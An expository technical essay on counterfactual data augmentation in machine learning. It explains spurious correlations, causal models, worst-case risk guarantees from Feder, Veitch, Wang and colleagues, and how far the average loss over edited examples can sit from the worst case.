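# Counterfactual data augmentation as approximate robustness to interventions on spurious attributes

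## What is counterfactual data augmentation, and what is it meant to protect against?

Counterfactual data augmentation means training machine-learning models on both ordinary examples and edited copies of them. An edited copy might show the same cow on a different background, or turn a negative film review into a positive one with as few changes as possible. It is meant to stop a model from relying on features that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere.

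Cows are the standard illustration. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger some photographs of cows. It tagged a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". They then measured the problem using camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the second was still more than double the first, so lighting and camera type probably account for part of the gap.

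Newer models have the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match pictures with captions. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place water birds and land birds on water or land. Average accuracy was 72 to 75%, but accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 51%, close to chance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found that OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly, but only 50% when the picture contained a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They had kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three other models by 30 points or more, so we can learn from their figures that the failure persists, but little about how common it is.

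The *loss* on an example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *training risk* is the average loss over the training examples, which ordinary training is designed to make small. An *environment* is a setting that produces data with its own statistics, such as one camera site or one hospital. *Distribution shift* means that the statistics at deployment differ from those in training. A *spurious attribute*, such as the pasture, is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not cause it, and whose correlation may change at deployment. *Core features*, such as the cow's shape, are the parts of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across the environments under consideration. *Out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on data from a different source than the training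 data. The camera-trap result at new sites is an example, and it has the usual drawback that several things changed at once.

Ordinary training minimises average error on the training set, so it does not discourage a model from using the background of an image to predict the label. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time. Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time, because some animals are small or blurred. Ordinary training favours the first. If the pairing is then reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the first is right 5% of the time and the second is still right 90% of the time. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls this reliance on the background a feature and not a bug, since it would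 be wasteful to ignore a useful correlation when nothing in the training objective discourages its use.

### Seeing a background, changing it, imagining it otherwise

Correlation alone cannot distinguish the grass from the cow, because both predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) argued in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that standard statistical tools have no concept of spuriousness, but that causal language provides one. On their account, an association is spurious when it comes from something like a shared cause rather than a causal path between the two variables.

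A *structural causal model* makes this precise. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Three variables are enough here: the label Y (cow or camel), the attribute C (grass or sand) and the input X (the photograph). The photograph depends on the other two and on noise N, which covers the animal's pose, the light, the camera angle and so on:

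$$X = f(Y, C, N)$$

Y and C correlate because they share a hidden cause, though neither causes the other. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) suggests that this cause could be the country where the photo was taken. Switzerland, for example, has many cows and green pastures but few camels or deserts.

In this model, *observing* sand differs from intervening on it. Most photographs that show sand also show camels, so P(Y | C = sand) is higher for camels than for cows. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value or distribution and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Putting sand under every animal does not turn cows into camels, so P(Y | do(C = sand)) equals P(Y), the overall share of each animal. Ilse and colleagues point out that a real intervention of this sort would mean physically moving a cow to a desert.

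The third is a *counterfactual*, and it concerns one particular example: what would this photograph of this cow have looked like if the ground had been sand and all else the same? Kaddour and colleagues draw the contrast with images. If one fixes the object and intervenes on the background, the resulting pictures may differ in all sorts of ways, whereas counterfactual versions of a single picture should look identical except for the background. Computing one takes three steps:

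1. *Abduction.* Work out from the photograph what the noise must have been: this pose, this light, this angle.
2. *Action.* Replace the mechanism that chose the ground with the constant "sand".
3. *Prediction.* Run the model forward again with the noise from the first step, and read off the new photograph.

Abduction is the hard part. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) stress in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that several sets of hidden circumstances can fit the same input, so an input generally has a range of possible counterfactuals rather than just one.

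Nobody knows the true function f for photographs or prose, so in practice someone edits the finished example and hopes the result is close to what f would have produced. According to Ilse and colleagues, this requires that editing a photograph give the same result as changing the landscape before the photograph was taken, with everything that depends on the label left unchanged. They add that in real applications there is usually no way to check that an edit has changed every feature it should.

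### What counts as the worst case

A model that ignores the ground gives up some accuracy in training in exchange for protection against a change in where animals stand. To say how much protection, one has to list the changes. The *worst-case risk* of a predictor is its largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions, and the *minimax predictor* is the one that makes this largest loss as small as possible:

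$$\min_{h}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big]$$

Here h is the predictor, ℓ the loss and 𝒫 the set. Everything depends on what goes into 𝒫. The set that matters for this subject is the one that Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, use. In the three-variable model it comes to

$$\mathcal{P} = \big\{\, P(Y)\,\tilde{P}(C \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Y, C) \;:\; \tilde{P}(C \mid Y) \text{ arbitrary} \,\big\}$$

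Across the distributions in 𝒫, the attribute's relation to the label, P̃(C | Y), can vary freely, while the frequency of each label and the way label and attribute together produce the input stay fixed. In the paper's example, Y is a patient's condition, X is a clinical note and C is the caregiver who wrote it. A hospital may send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can rely on writing style instead of symptoms. Another hospital will assign its patients differently, and 𝒫 includes a distribution for every possible assignment.

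In the example of cows and camels, 𝒫 includes a world where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The classifier that uses the ground has its worst-case error there, 100%, while the one that uses the animal has an error of 10%, as it does everywhere else in 𝒫. 𝒫 does not include worlds where cows become more or less common, where there is fog, or where the ground is of a kind that never appeared in training. A guarantee over 𝒫 therefore covers only one kind of change, including the most extreme case of it.

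*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) approaches the same problem at the level of individual examples. A predictor has *counterfactual invariance* if its output stays the same when only the spurious attribute of an example changes: h(X(c)) = h(X(c′)) for every pair of values c and c′, where X(c) is the input as it would have been with attribute c. Counterfactual invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that outputs "cow" for every input also satisfies the definition.

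Invariance can also throw away useful information. Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment is treated as the spurious attribute. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, and the detail helps readers. An invariant predictor has to ignore that detail because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues single out the case where the attribute is *purely spurious*: given its value and the part of the input it does not affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Whether invariance and the minimax predictor coincide depends largely on this condition.

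The direction of causation between input and label also matters, a distinction that goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). In the *anticausal* direction, the label causes the input, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7, or an animal's species shapes its photograph. In the *causal* direction, the input causes the label, as when shoppers read a review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In the anticausal case, the way labels give rise to inputs can be expected to stay stable, which is what the set 𝒫 above assumes. In the causal case, the stable relationship is instead how inputs give rise to labels, so the set of possible shifts has to be written differently. Veitch and colleagues hold the causal relations and the label frequencies fixed while hidden common causes, or the rules for including examples in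 the data, vary. The same task can be hard to classify, since a photograph's label is a cause if it means the species and an effect if it means what an annotator typed after looking.

### Two kinds of edit

The term "counterfactual data augmentation" refers to two rather different practices. One is the *label-preserving edit*, which changes a spurious attribute and keeps the label. For example, in work on coreference, the task of deciding which words refer to the same thing, "he" can be changed to "she" in "The doctor ran because he is late", and the pronoun still refers to the doctor. With images, one can cut out a bird and paste it onto a new background without changing the bird.

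A *label-changing edit* changes only what is needed to make a different label correct. In one of the film review rewrites that Kaushik and colleagues collected, one of the "worst" ever sports scenes becomes one of the "wildest", and the rating rises from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, while the sport and the genre stay the same. Similarly, an image model could add fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray, changing the diagnosis but nothing else about the patient.

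Label-preserving and label-changing edits are both meant to weaken the correlation between attribute and label. Label-preserving edits make each label appear with many values of the attribute, while label-changing edits make each value of the attribute appear with more than one label. Either way, the attribute should become a poor predictor of the label. Label-preserving edits require somebody to know in advance which attribute is spurious, whereas label-changing edits only require an editor who knows what makes the label true and can leave everything else unchanged.

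The *generator* produces the edits. It can be a person, a rule such as a dictionary of word swaps, a language model or an image model. According to Feder and colleagues, human edits to text are accurate but expensive, keyword rules miss many cases, and generative models write fluently but have trouble producing meaningful counterfactuals.

### From swapped pronouns to generated X-rays

The method began as a remedy for gender bias. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named it and defined it as adding, for every training pair (x, y), the pair (c(x), y), where c is the edit and y stays the same. Their edit used a dictionary to swap gendered words, with exceptions so that, for example, "Queen" in "Queen Elizabeth" was left unchanged. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) independently proposed much the same idea, after finding that over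 80% of the entities with a gendered pronoun in a standard corpus were male.

Changing one attribute of a text and leaving the rest alone can be difficult. Word swaps work tolerably in English but badly in languages with grammatical gender. Making the Spanish *el ingeniero experto* (the skilled engineer) feminine, for example, means changing all three words, to *la ingeniera experta*. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that works out which other words must change, and reported that it reduced a measure of stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

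Later in 2019, Kaushik and colleagues used the other kind of edit for a broader purpose. They hired crowd workers to rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label applied, hoping this would make classifiers more accurate on data from other sources. Each rewritten review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, so the method is cheap for a few thousand examples but expensive for a few million.

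Language models made counterfactuals much easier to produce. Feder and colleagues used one in 2023 to rewrite clinical notes in the style of other caregivers. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) identified phrases that predict the label in pairs of sentences, then used a language model to edit the pairs so that the same phrase appeared with conflicting labels. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used both kinds of edit to train reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. Some edits made an answer better or worse in one respect, while other pairs of answers were labeled "tie" to teach the reward model what to ignore.

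Researchers have since applied the method to image models. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) added generated chest X-rays to a dataset to weaken a strong correlation between fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex. The quality of the generator remains a concern. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), slow generation and poor image quality have long limited one such method of correcting image classifiers.

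### An average and a maximum

For label-preserving edits, what all this training minimises is simple to write down. With N examples and K possible values of the attribute, Feder and colleagues define the loss over the augmented data as

$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big)$$

where x̂ᵢ(c) is the generator's version of example i with attribute value c. Every version counts equally. The worst-case risk works quite differently: for each label it puts all the weight on whichever attribute value gives the model the most trouble. A classifier that handles cows well on nine backgrounds and fails on the tenth can have a low average and a terrible worst case. Why, then, should an average over edited examples say anything about a worst case?

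## When does training on perfect edits give the worst-case optimum?

Feder and colleagues prove that when edits preserve the label and contain no errors, the average loss over edited examples equals the expected loss under a distribution in 𝒫 where the attribute is unrelated to the label. They also prove that the classifier minimizing this loss has no higher expected loss under any other distribution in 𝒫. That classifier therefore also minimizes the worst-case loss over 𝒫.

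### From edited copies to a world without the correlation

The proof needs one more variable. Let X\* stand for everything in the input that bears on the label and that the attribute does not affect. In a clinical note, X\* is the information about the patient's condition, whoever wrote it down. The label produces X\*, and X\* and the attribute C together produce the input X. The set of possible worlds is then

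$$\mathcal{P} = \big\{\, P(Y)\,P(X^*\mid Y)\,\tilde{P}(C\mid Y)\,P(X\mid X^*, C) \;:\; \tilde{P}(C\mid Y) \text{ arbitrary} \,\big\}$$

As before, only the assignment of patients to caregivers, P̃(C | Y), varies. Feder and colleagues also assume that X\* = e(X) for some function e, meaning that a good enough reader could recover the medical facts from any note, whoever wrote it.

Now imagine having, for every patient, the note that each of the K caregivers would have written. Write X(c) for caregiver c's version. With unlimited data, the average loss over all versions is

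$$R_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X(c)), Y)\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\mid do(C=c)\big] = R_{P_\perp}(h)$$

The middle expression replaces the rewritten notes with notes from a hospital where caregiver c sees every patient. This is valid because changing the caregiver doesn't change the patient's condition, so the original label still applies to the new note. Averaging over the K imaginary hospitals gives P⊥, the member of 𝒫 in which every patient is equally likely to see any caregiver. Training on perfect edits therefore amounts to training on data from P⊥.

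### Why no other world is harder

A classifier that uses only X\* has the same risk in every member of 𝒫, because X\* and Y have the same joint distribution in all of them. Reassigning the caregivers therefore cannot change the classifier's risk.

The best classifier under P⊥ is of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given a note x is

$$P_\perp(y\mid x)\;\propto\; P(y)\,P(e(x)\mid y)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}P(x\mid e(x), c)$$

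The last factor is the probability of this particular wording given the medical facts, averaged over caregivers. It is the same for every label, so it cancels when one compares labels, and only the medical facts remain. In the training data, the corresponding factor would be an average weighted by P(c | y). Those weights depend on the label, so writing style helps predict the label.

Call the best classifier under P⊥ h\*. For any other classifier h,

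$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(h)\;\ge\; R_{P_\perp}(h)\;\ge\; R_{P_\perp}(h^*)\;=\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(h^*)$$

The first inequality holds because P⊥ is in 𝒫, the second because h\* has the lowest risk under P⊥, and the equality because h\* has the same risk under every distribution in 𝒫. So no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than h\*. This is Lemma 1 of Feder and colleagues, with the share of wrong answers as the loss. They credit the claim to *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), which used binary labels and attributes.

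The lemma applies only to the classifier that minimises the average. For other classifiers, the average can be well below the worst-case risk, so the lemma's guarantee does not extend to a model that only gets close to the minimum.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has a core feature that matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, and an attribute that matches it 90% of the time in training. The feature and the attribute are independent given the label. Wang and Veitch (2022) use these figures for one of the training environments in a toy problem in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

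The core feature and the attribute disagree in 30% of the training examples. In those cases the attribute is right three times out of four, so ordinary training produces a classifier that follows the attribute. This classifier is right 90% of the time in training and never right in the worst case, where the attribute always points to the wrong label.

If every example now appears twice, once with each value of the attribute and with the same label both times, the attribute matches the label only half the time. The attribute and the core feature disagree in 50% of the augmented examples, and in those the core feature is now right 75% of the time. The trained classifier therefore follows the core feature and is 75% accurate however the attribute is set.

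A cautious compromise might seem better still, for instance to answer when the two agree and toss a coin when they don't. It isn't:

| Rule | Training data | Augmented data | Attribute always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the attribute | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Answer if both agree, else toss a coin | 82.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Follow the core feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |

No rule can beat 75% in the worst case, because no rule beats 75% on the augmented data, and the augmented data are themselves a possible deployment. Choosing the worst-case optimum loses 15 points of accuracy for as long as the old correlation lasts. It improves accuracy only if the attribute matches the label less than 75% of the time at deployment, so someone who is confident that this won't happen has no reason to choose it.

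### When the input blends label and attribute

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the input reveals X\*. The assumption can fail if the attribute hides the core features, as darkness hides an animal's markings, or if every measurement mixes the two. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, construct a case of mixing. The label y and the attribute c are both numbers, and so are the two parts of the input:

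$$x_1 = y - c + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + c + \text{less noise}$$

Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels c and leaves only y and noise. But the best predictor under P⊥ gives more weight to x₂, because x₂ is more precise, so its predictions still depend slightly on c. This does no harm as long as c is independent of y. But if c falls steeply as y rises, the remaining c pushes the predictions the wrong way. Puli and colleagues show that the predictor can then do worse than one that ignores the input. Perfect edits don't prevent this, because they only reproduce P⊥.

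Their remedy is to look for a summary of the input such that, under P⊥, the attribute gives no further information about the label once the summary is known. The sum x₁ + x₂ has this property. A predictor based on such a summary does at least as well as guessing without the input in every member of the set. If the whole input has the property, the best predictor under P⊥ is minimax, provided that the set includes sufficiently varied relations between attribute and label. An input that reveals X\* always has this property.

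It also matters that label frequencies stay fixed, because editing backgrounds gives no protection against changes in them. Wang and Veitch point out that when the label causes the input, a change in label frequencies changes even an invariant predictor's risk, in proportion to the change. For example, a classifier that is right about 90% of camels and 60% of cows has an accuracy of 75% when the two are equally common, but 63% when nine in ten animals are cows.

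### Complete edits, or forced agreement

Lemma 1 covers tasks in which the label causes the input. Wang and Veitch's Theorem 9 holds in either causal direction. In their setting, the attribute affects the input but not the label, and the attribute and label correlate through a hidden common cause whose distribution varies between environments. Their main example is a model that screens retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. It performed differently across 11 clinics in Thailand, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

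The theorem has three conditions:

1. Every edit is label-preserving in a strict sense: it turns X(c) into X(c′) for some other value c′, exactly as if only the attribute had changed.
2. The edits together produce every value of the attribute for each example.
3. Either the attribute is purely spurious, or training forces the model to treat all versions of an example alike.

Training then yields the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the original data.

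The two options in the last condition work in different ways. Suppose first that the attribute is purely spurious, and write X^⊥ for the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. The edits break the link between attribute and label, so the augmented data have the distribution

$$\tilde{P}(X, Y) = \tilde{P}(X)\,P(Y\mid X^{\perp})$$

The best prediction for any input then depends only on X^⊥, so the model becomes invariant without an explicit constraint. Forced agreement imposes invariance directly, because a model that gives the same output for every version of every example is counterfactually invariant by definition. Training on the original data then picks the most accurate such model. Agreement also makes the average loss over edits equal to the maximum, because all versions of an example have the same loss.

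Edits must preserve the label. In a photograph of the retina, an editor can safely change the lighting but not the number of broken blood vessels. Wang and Veitch give the example of birds, where a change of colour may turn one species into another. A model trained on recoloured birds with their old labels learns to ignore a feature it needs. In the 75%/90% example, if an editor accidentally randomised the core feature along with the attribute, neither would predict the label, and the classifier could do no better than chance.

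If the edits leave out some values of the spurious attribute, part of the correlation remains. Suppose the edits swap grass and sand, but all the pictures with snow show cows, and no edit puts a camel in snow. Snow then still perfectly predicts a cow. Wang and Veitch add that deep networks sometimes memorise the particular transformations in their training data and fail on others. They call complete label-preserving augmentation the gold standard, but say that complete enumeration is generally impossible because in practice nobody knows all the spurious attributes.

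Finally, suppose that the attribute isn't purely spurious and that training doesn't force the model's predictions on an example and its edited copy to agree. Let the input be a single mark that appears exactly when the label and the attribute are both 1. In the augmented data, with balanced labels, the label is certainly 1 if the mark is present and is 1 with probability one third if it is absent. A trained model will learn this, so its prediction for an example with label 1 changes when the attribute does. Forcing agreement would make the model give the same answer for every input.

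Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, reach a guarantee like Lemma 1 by minimising a maximum directly. They assume that the label depends on the input only through some core feature, such as the shape of a horse, plus independent noise. Their transformations, such as flipping or rotating the picture, change the input but not this feature. They prove that the best predictor based on the core feature minimises the largest expected loss over all such transformations, and also over all environments with the same causal mechanism. Training needs data from only one environment, but if several predictors attain the minimum over transformations, it might find a different one. They also show that a suitable subset of the transformations suffices if the model's output is invariant to every transformation in the subset. In practice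 they penalise differences between the outputs for original and transformed examples, which is a soft version of forced agreement.

### When invariance gives up too much

Theorem 9 yields an invariant predictor, which need not be minimax. Veitch and colleagues prove this with very simple examples. In one, the input is a copy of the attribute and the label is a copy of the input. An invariant predictor must then give the same output for every input, even though a predictor that copies the input is correct in every environment.

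In another of their cases, a mark appears only if the label and attribute are both 1. The invariant predictor again gives a constant probability. A predictor that switches to probability 1 for the label being 1 when the mark is present has lower risk in every environment where the mark ever appears. The two have the same worst-case risk if the set of shifts is wide enough to include an environment where the mark never appears. Otherwise, the predictor that uses the mark has lower worst-case risk.

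Something similar can happen with real text. Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the attribute is genre. Veitch and colleagues imagine that Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. His name then carries information about rating and genre jointly, so an invariant predictor can't use it, even if the pattern holds in every environment. When the input causes the label, the equivalent example is the detail in enthusiastic product reviews.

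So Veitch and colleagues ask two separate questions: whether the best invariant predictor in training is still the best invariant predictor elsewhere (their Theorem 4.2), and whether it is also minimax among all predictors (Theorem 4.4). As before, the environments differ only in a hidden common cause or in *selection*, the rule for which examples enter the data, such as including only films with at least 100 reviews. For squared error and cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, the conditions are:

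| How the data arise | Best invariant predictor carries over | It is also minimax |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Always | If the attribute is purely spurious and there is overlap |
| Input causes label, selection only | If the attribute is purely spurious | If there is also overlap |
| Input causes label, hidden common cause only | If the attribute is purely spurious and effects are additive | If there is also overlap |

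Additivity means that the core features and the hidden cause contribute separately to the label. Suppose the label is a review's helpfulness votes and the hidden cause is product type. If book buyers give every review the same number of extra votes, the effect of good argument on votes stays the same when the mix of products changes. But if electronics buyers want technical detail and book buyers find it tedious, the relation between core features and votes depends on the mix. We can then learn little about one environment from another, with or without edits.

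*Overlap* means that every attribute value in the data occurs with at least two different labels. The proof requires overlap to construct a bad environment for any predictor that relies on the attribute. The construction takes the combinations of attribute and label where the predictor gains an advantage, keeps the attribute, and changes the label. In an environment that selects these reversed combinations, relying on the attribute hurts the predictor. If every horror film in the data has a low rating, however, selection cannot produce an environment with well-rated horror films, because it can only remove films. Genre is then a reliable clue in every environment that selection can create, so ignoring it lowers accuracy with no benefit.

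Feder and colleagues' set 𝒫 doesn't have this limitation, because it allows any caregiver to see any patient, including pairings that never occurred in training. Perfect edits can supply examples of those pairings.

### Why edit rather than reweight?

There is a simpler way to imitate P⊥, which needs no edits at all. One gives each training example the weight

$$w(y,c) = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

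so that rare combinations of label and attribute count for more. With infinite data, the weighted loss equals the risk under P⊥, and reweighting finds the same minimax classifier as perfect edits. It requires only a record of each example's attribute, whereas an editor has to know how the attribute shapes the input.

With finite data, however, reweighting depends on a few examples. In the 75%/90% case, examples whose attribute matches the label have a weight of about 0.56, and the others have a weight of 5. Out of 1,000 examples, about 100 carry half the total weight. If the attribute matched the label 99% of the time, about 10 would, and any peculiarity of those 10 would strongly influence the model. Makar and colleagues warn that reweighting alone has high variance for this reason, and they add a penalty for encoding the attribute in the model's internal representation.

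Feder and colleagues express the difficulty as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}_w(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where R̂_w is the weighted training loss, N is the number of examples, and d₂ and d_∞ measure how strongly attribute and label depend on each other. For weights of this form, the relevant d₂ is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. (The paper prints the ratio of distributions the other way up. In this example that version of d₂ could never exceed 2, which would hide most of the problem.)

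| How often the attribute matches the label | Largest weight | Average squared weight | Roughly how many unweighted examples 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 99% | 50 | 25 | 40 |

With perfect edits, the extra term is only √(log(1/δ)/N), however strong the correlation. N is still the number of original examples. Feder and colleagues stress that edited copies contribute knowledge of how the attribute affects the input, not additional independent data. Errors in the edits add further terms to the bound, so the advantage depends on that knowledge being correct.

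Reweighting fails when the correlation is 100%, a case Makar and colleagues rule out by assumption. If no training picture shows a cow on sand, there is none to upweight, but a perfect editor could still create one. Editing is therefore most attractive when the correlation is nearly total and somebody understands the attribute well. When the correlation is mild, reweighting works nearly as well and avoids the risk of bad edits.

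### Random changes instead of a full set of versions

So far, the editor has had a list of attribute values and has produced one version for each. Much ordinary image augmentation is cruder: it changes colours or angles at random, without anyone knowing what value the attribute had. Ilse and colleagues explain when this also works. They separate the features of a photograph that come from its surroundings, such as colours and textures, from those that come from the label, such as the animal's shape. Write S for the surroundings, A for the animal and f for the process that produces the photograph. Their requirement that an edit match a real change of landscape then becomes

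$$\text{aug}\big(f(S, A)\big) = f\big(do(S), A\big)$$

Here the intervention is a noise intervention, which sets S to a random value. Each edited picture is one counterfactual, and averaging over many of them for each photograph approximates an average over all its counterfactuals, much as the K caregivers' notes did. Random hue changes are an example, since hue is an angle on the colour wheel and the edit rotates it by a random amount.

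Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose among augmentations. For each candidate, they train a classifier to recognise which environment a picture came from, then select the augmentation that makes this hardest. If the classifier can no longer tell, the edits have removed most of what the environment contributed. The test does not check whether the edits have also removed part of the animal. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that augmentation can still help if it weakens the spurious correlation more than it damages the core features.

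Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, rely on even weaker assumptions. They study prediction in the causal direction, where the outcome is a function f of the input plus the effect of hidden factors that also influence the input. An augmentation is *outcome-invariant* if it leaves f unchanged. The augmented data then have exactly the same distribution as data from a *soft intervention*, which changes the mechanism producing the input without fixing the input's value. This result does not require a causal model detailed enough to determine what any individual example would have looked like.

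The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. In a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that such augmentation never makes the estimate of f worse than ordinary training. It improves the estimate only if the random changes affect features through which the hidden factors mislead the model, and even then some error may remain. For example, if a spurious feature is uncorrelated with the other features, adding noise with the same variance as the feature halves its coefficient in a linear regression, and noise with ten times the variance cuts it to one eleventh. No finite amount of noise brings the coefficient to zero, whereas a full set of perfect edits removes the spurious correlation completely.

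To get closer to a worst-case guarantee, Akbar and colleagues combine augmentation with a method adapted from instrumental-variable regression, which estimates causal effects from a source of random variation in the input. In the linear model, the combination minimises the largest loss over all augmentations up to a chosen strength. They tested it on 12 datasets from an optical device, where a model predicts a light sensor's voltage from a nine-pixel image and a hidden control affects both the image and the voltage. Adding random noise to the inputs brought the model closer to the true relation than ordinary training did, and the combined method brought it closer still.

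## How far can the average loss over edits be from the worst case?

In practice, training usually stops near the minimum of the average loss, where Lemma 1 gives no guarantee. How badly the resulting classifier can do depends partly on which of at least three quantities "worst case" refers to.

### Three worst cases

As before, the attribute has K values, and X(c) is the input as it would have been with value c. Write A(h) for R_aug(h), the average loss that augmentation minimises. One can compare it with three maxima:

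$$W_{\text{value}}(h) = \max_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X(c)), Y)\big]$$

$$W_{\text{label}}(h) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X(c)), y)\mid Y=y\big]$$

$$W_{\text{example}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_c\,\ell(h(X(c)), Y)\big]$$

In W_value, every example has the same attribute value, as if one caregiver wrote every note in a hospital. In W_label, each label has its own worst value, as if all cows stood on sand and all camels on grass. This is the worst case over 𝒫, the set that Lemma 1 covers. In W_example, each example has its own worst value, as if each patient saw whichever caregiver would describe that patient most confusingly. This case is outside 𝒫, because assignments in 𝒫 depend only on the patient's condition.

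For any loss that is never negative, the four quantities are ordered:

$$A \;\le\; W_{\text{value}} \;\le\; W_{\text{label}} \;\le\; W_{\text{example}} \;\le\; K\,A$$

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The next two hold because each maximum allows a freer choice of attribute value than the one before. The last holds because the largest of K non-negative losses is at most their sum, which is K times their average. This holds for every example, so it also holds in expectation.

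The table shows how far apart the quantities can be. Its first three rows use the earlier example in which a core feature matches the label 75% of the time and the attribute has two values. The last row describes a classifier that labels each animal correctly on nine of ten backgrounds, where the background it gets wrong differs from animal to animal.

| Error rate of each rule | Average | One value for all | Worst value per label | Worst value per example |
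|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the attribute | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer if both agree, else toss a coin | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Follow the core feature | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fail on one background in ten, varying by animal | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

If everyone has the same attribute value, the rule that follows the attribute gives everyone the same answer and is right half the time. Its average loss then equals W_value, even though the rule is as far from invariant as possible. The average loss equals W_example only if all versions of each example have the same loss, as they do under the forced agreement of Wang and Veitch's Theorem 9. With two labels and a loss of 0 or 1, only a counterfactually invariant classifier meets this condition.

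The first and last rows reach the upper bound exactly, so no smaller multiple of the average would be a valid bound in general. But for most classifiers the bound is very loose. With 1,000 combinations of background, light and camera angle, an average error of 0.2% gives an upper bound of 200%, which rules out nothing. Noise in the task can also make the bound uninformative. If even the best classifier is wrong 25% of the time, just ten attribute values give a bound of 250%.

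For W_value, one can remove the effect of noise. Let r\* be the error of the best classifier that uses only core features. Under the conditions of Lemma 1, no classifier has a lower error than r\* at any attribute value, so the argument about sums also applies to the errors in excess of r\*:

$$W_{\text{value}} - r^* \;\le\; K\,(A - r^*)$$

With r\* = 25%, an average error of 26% and ten values, W_value is then at most 35%. The same argument fails for W_label, because a classifier can have an error below r\* on one label by accepting a higher error on the other. For example, the coin-tossing rule's average error is 12.5 points above r\*, but its W_label is 37.5 points above, three times as much even though there are only two attribute values.

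### Ten backgrounds and two classifiers

Suppose there are ten equally common backgrounds. Classifier f has an error rate of 0.05 on nine of them and 0.95 on the tenth. Classifier g has an error rate of 0.20 on all ten. Then

$$A(f) = \frac{9\times 0.05 + 0.95}{10} = 0.14, \qquad W_{\text{value}}(f) = 0.95$$

while both quantities are 0.20 for g. Training that minimises the average picks f, and training that minimises the maximum picks g.

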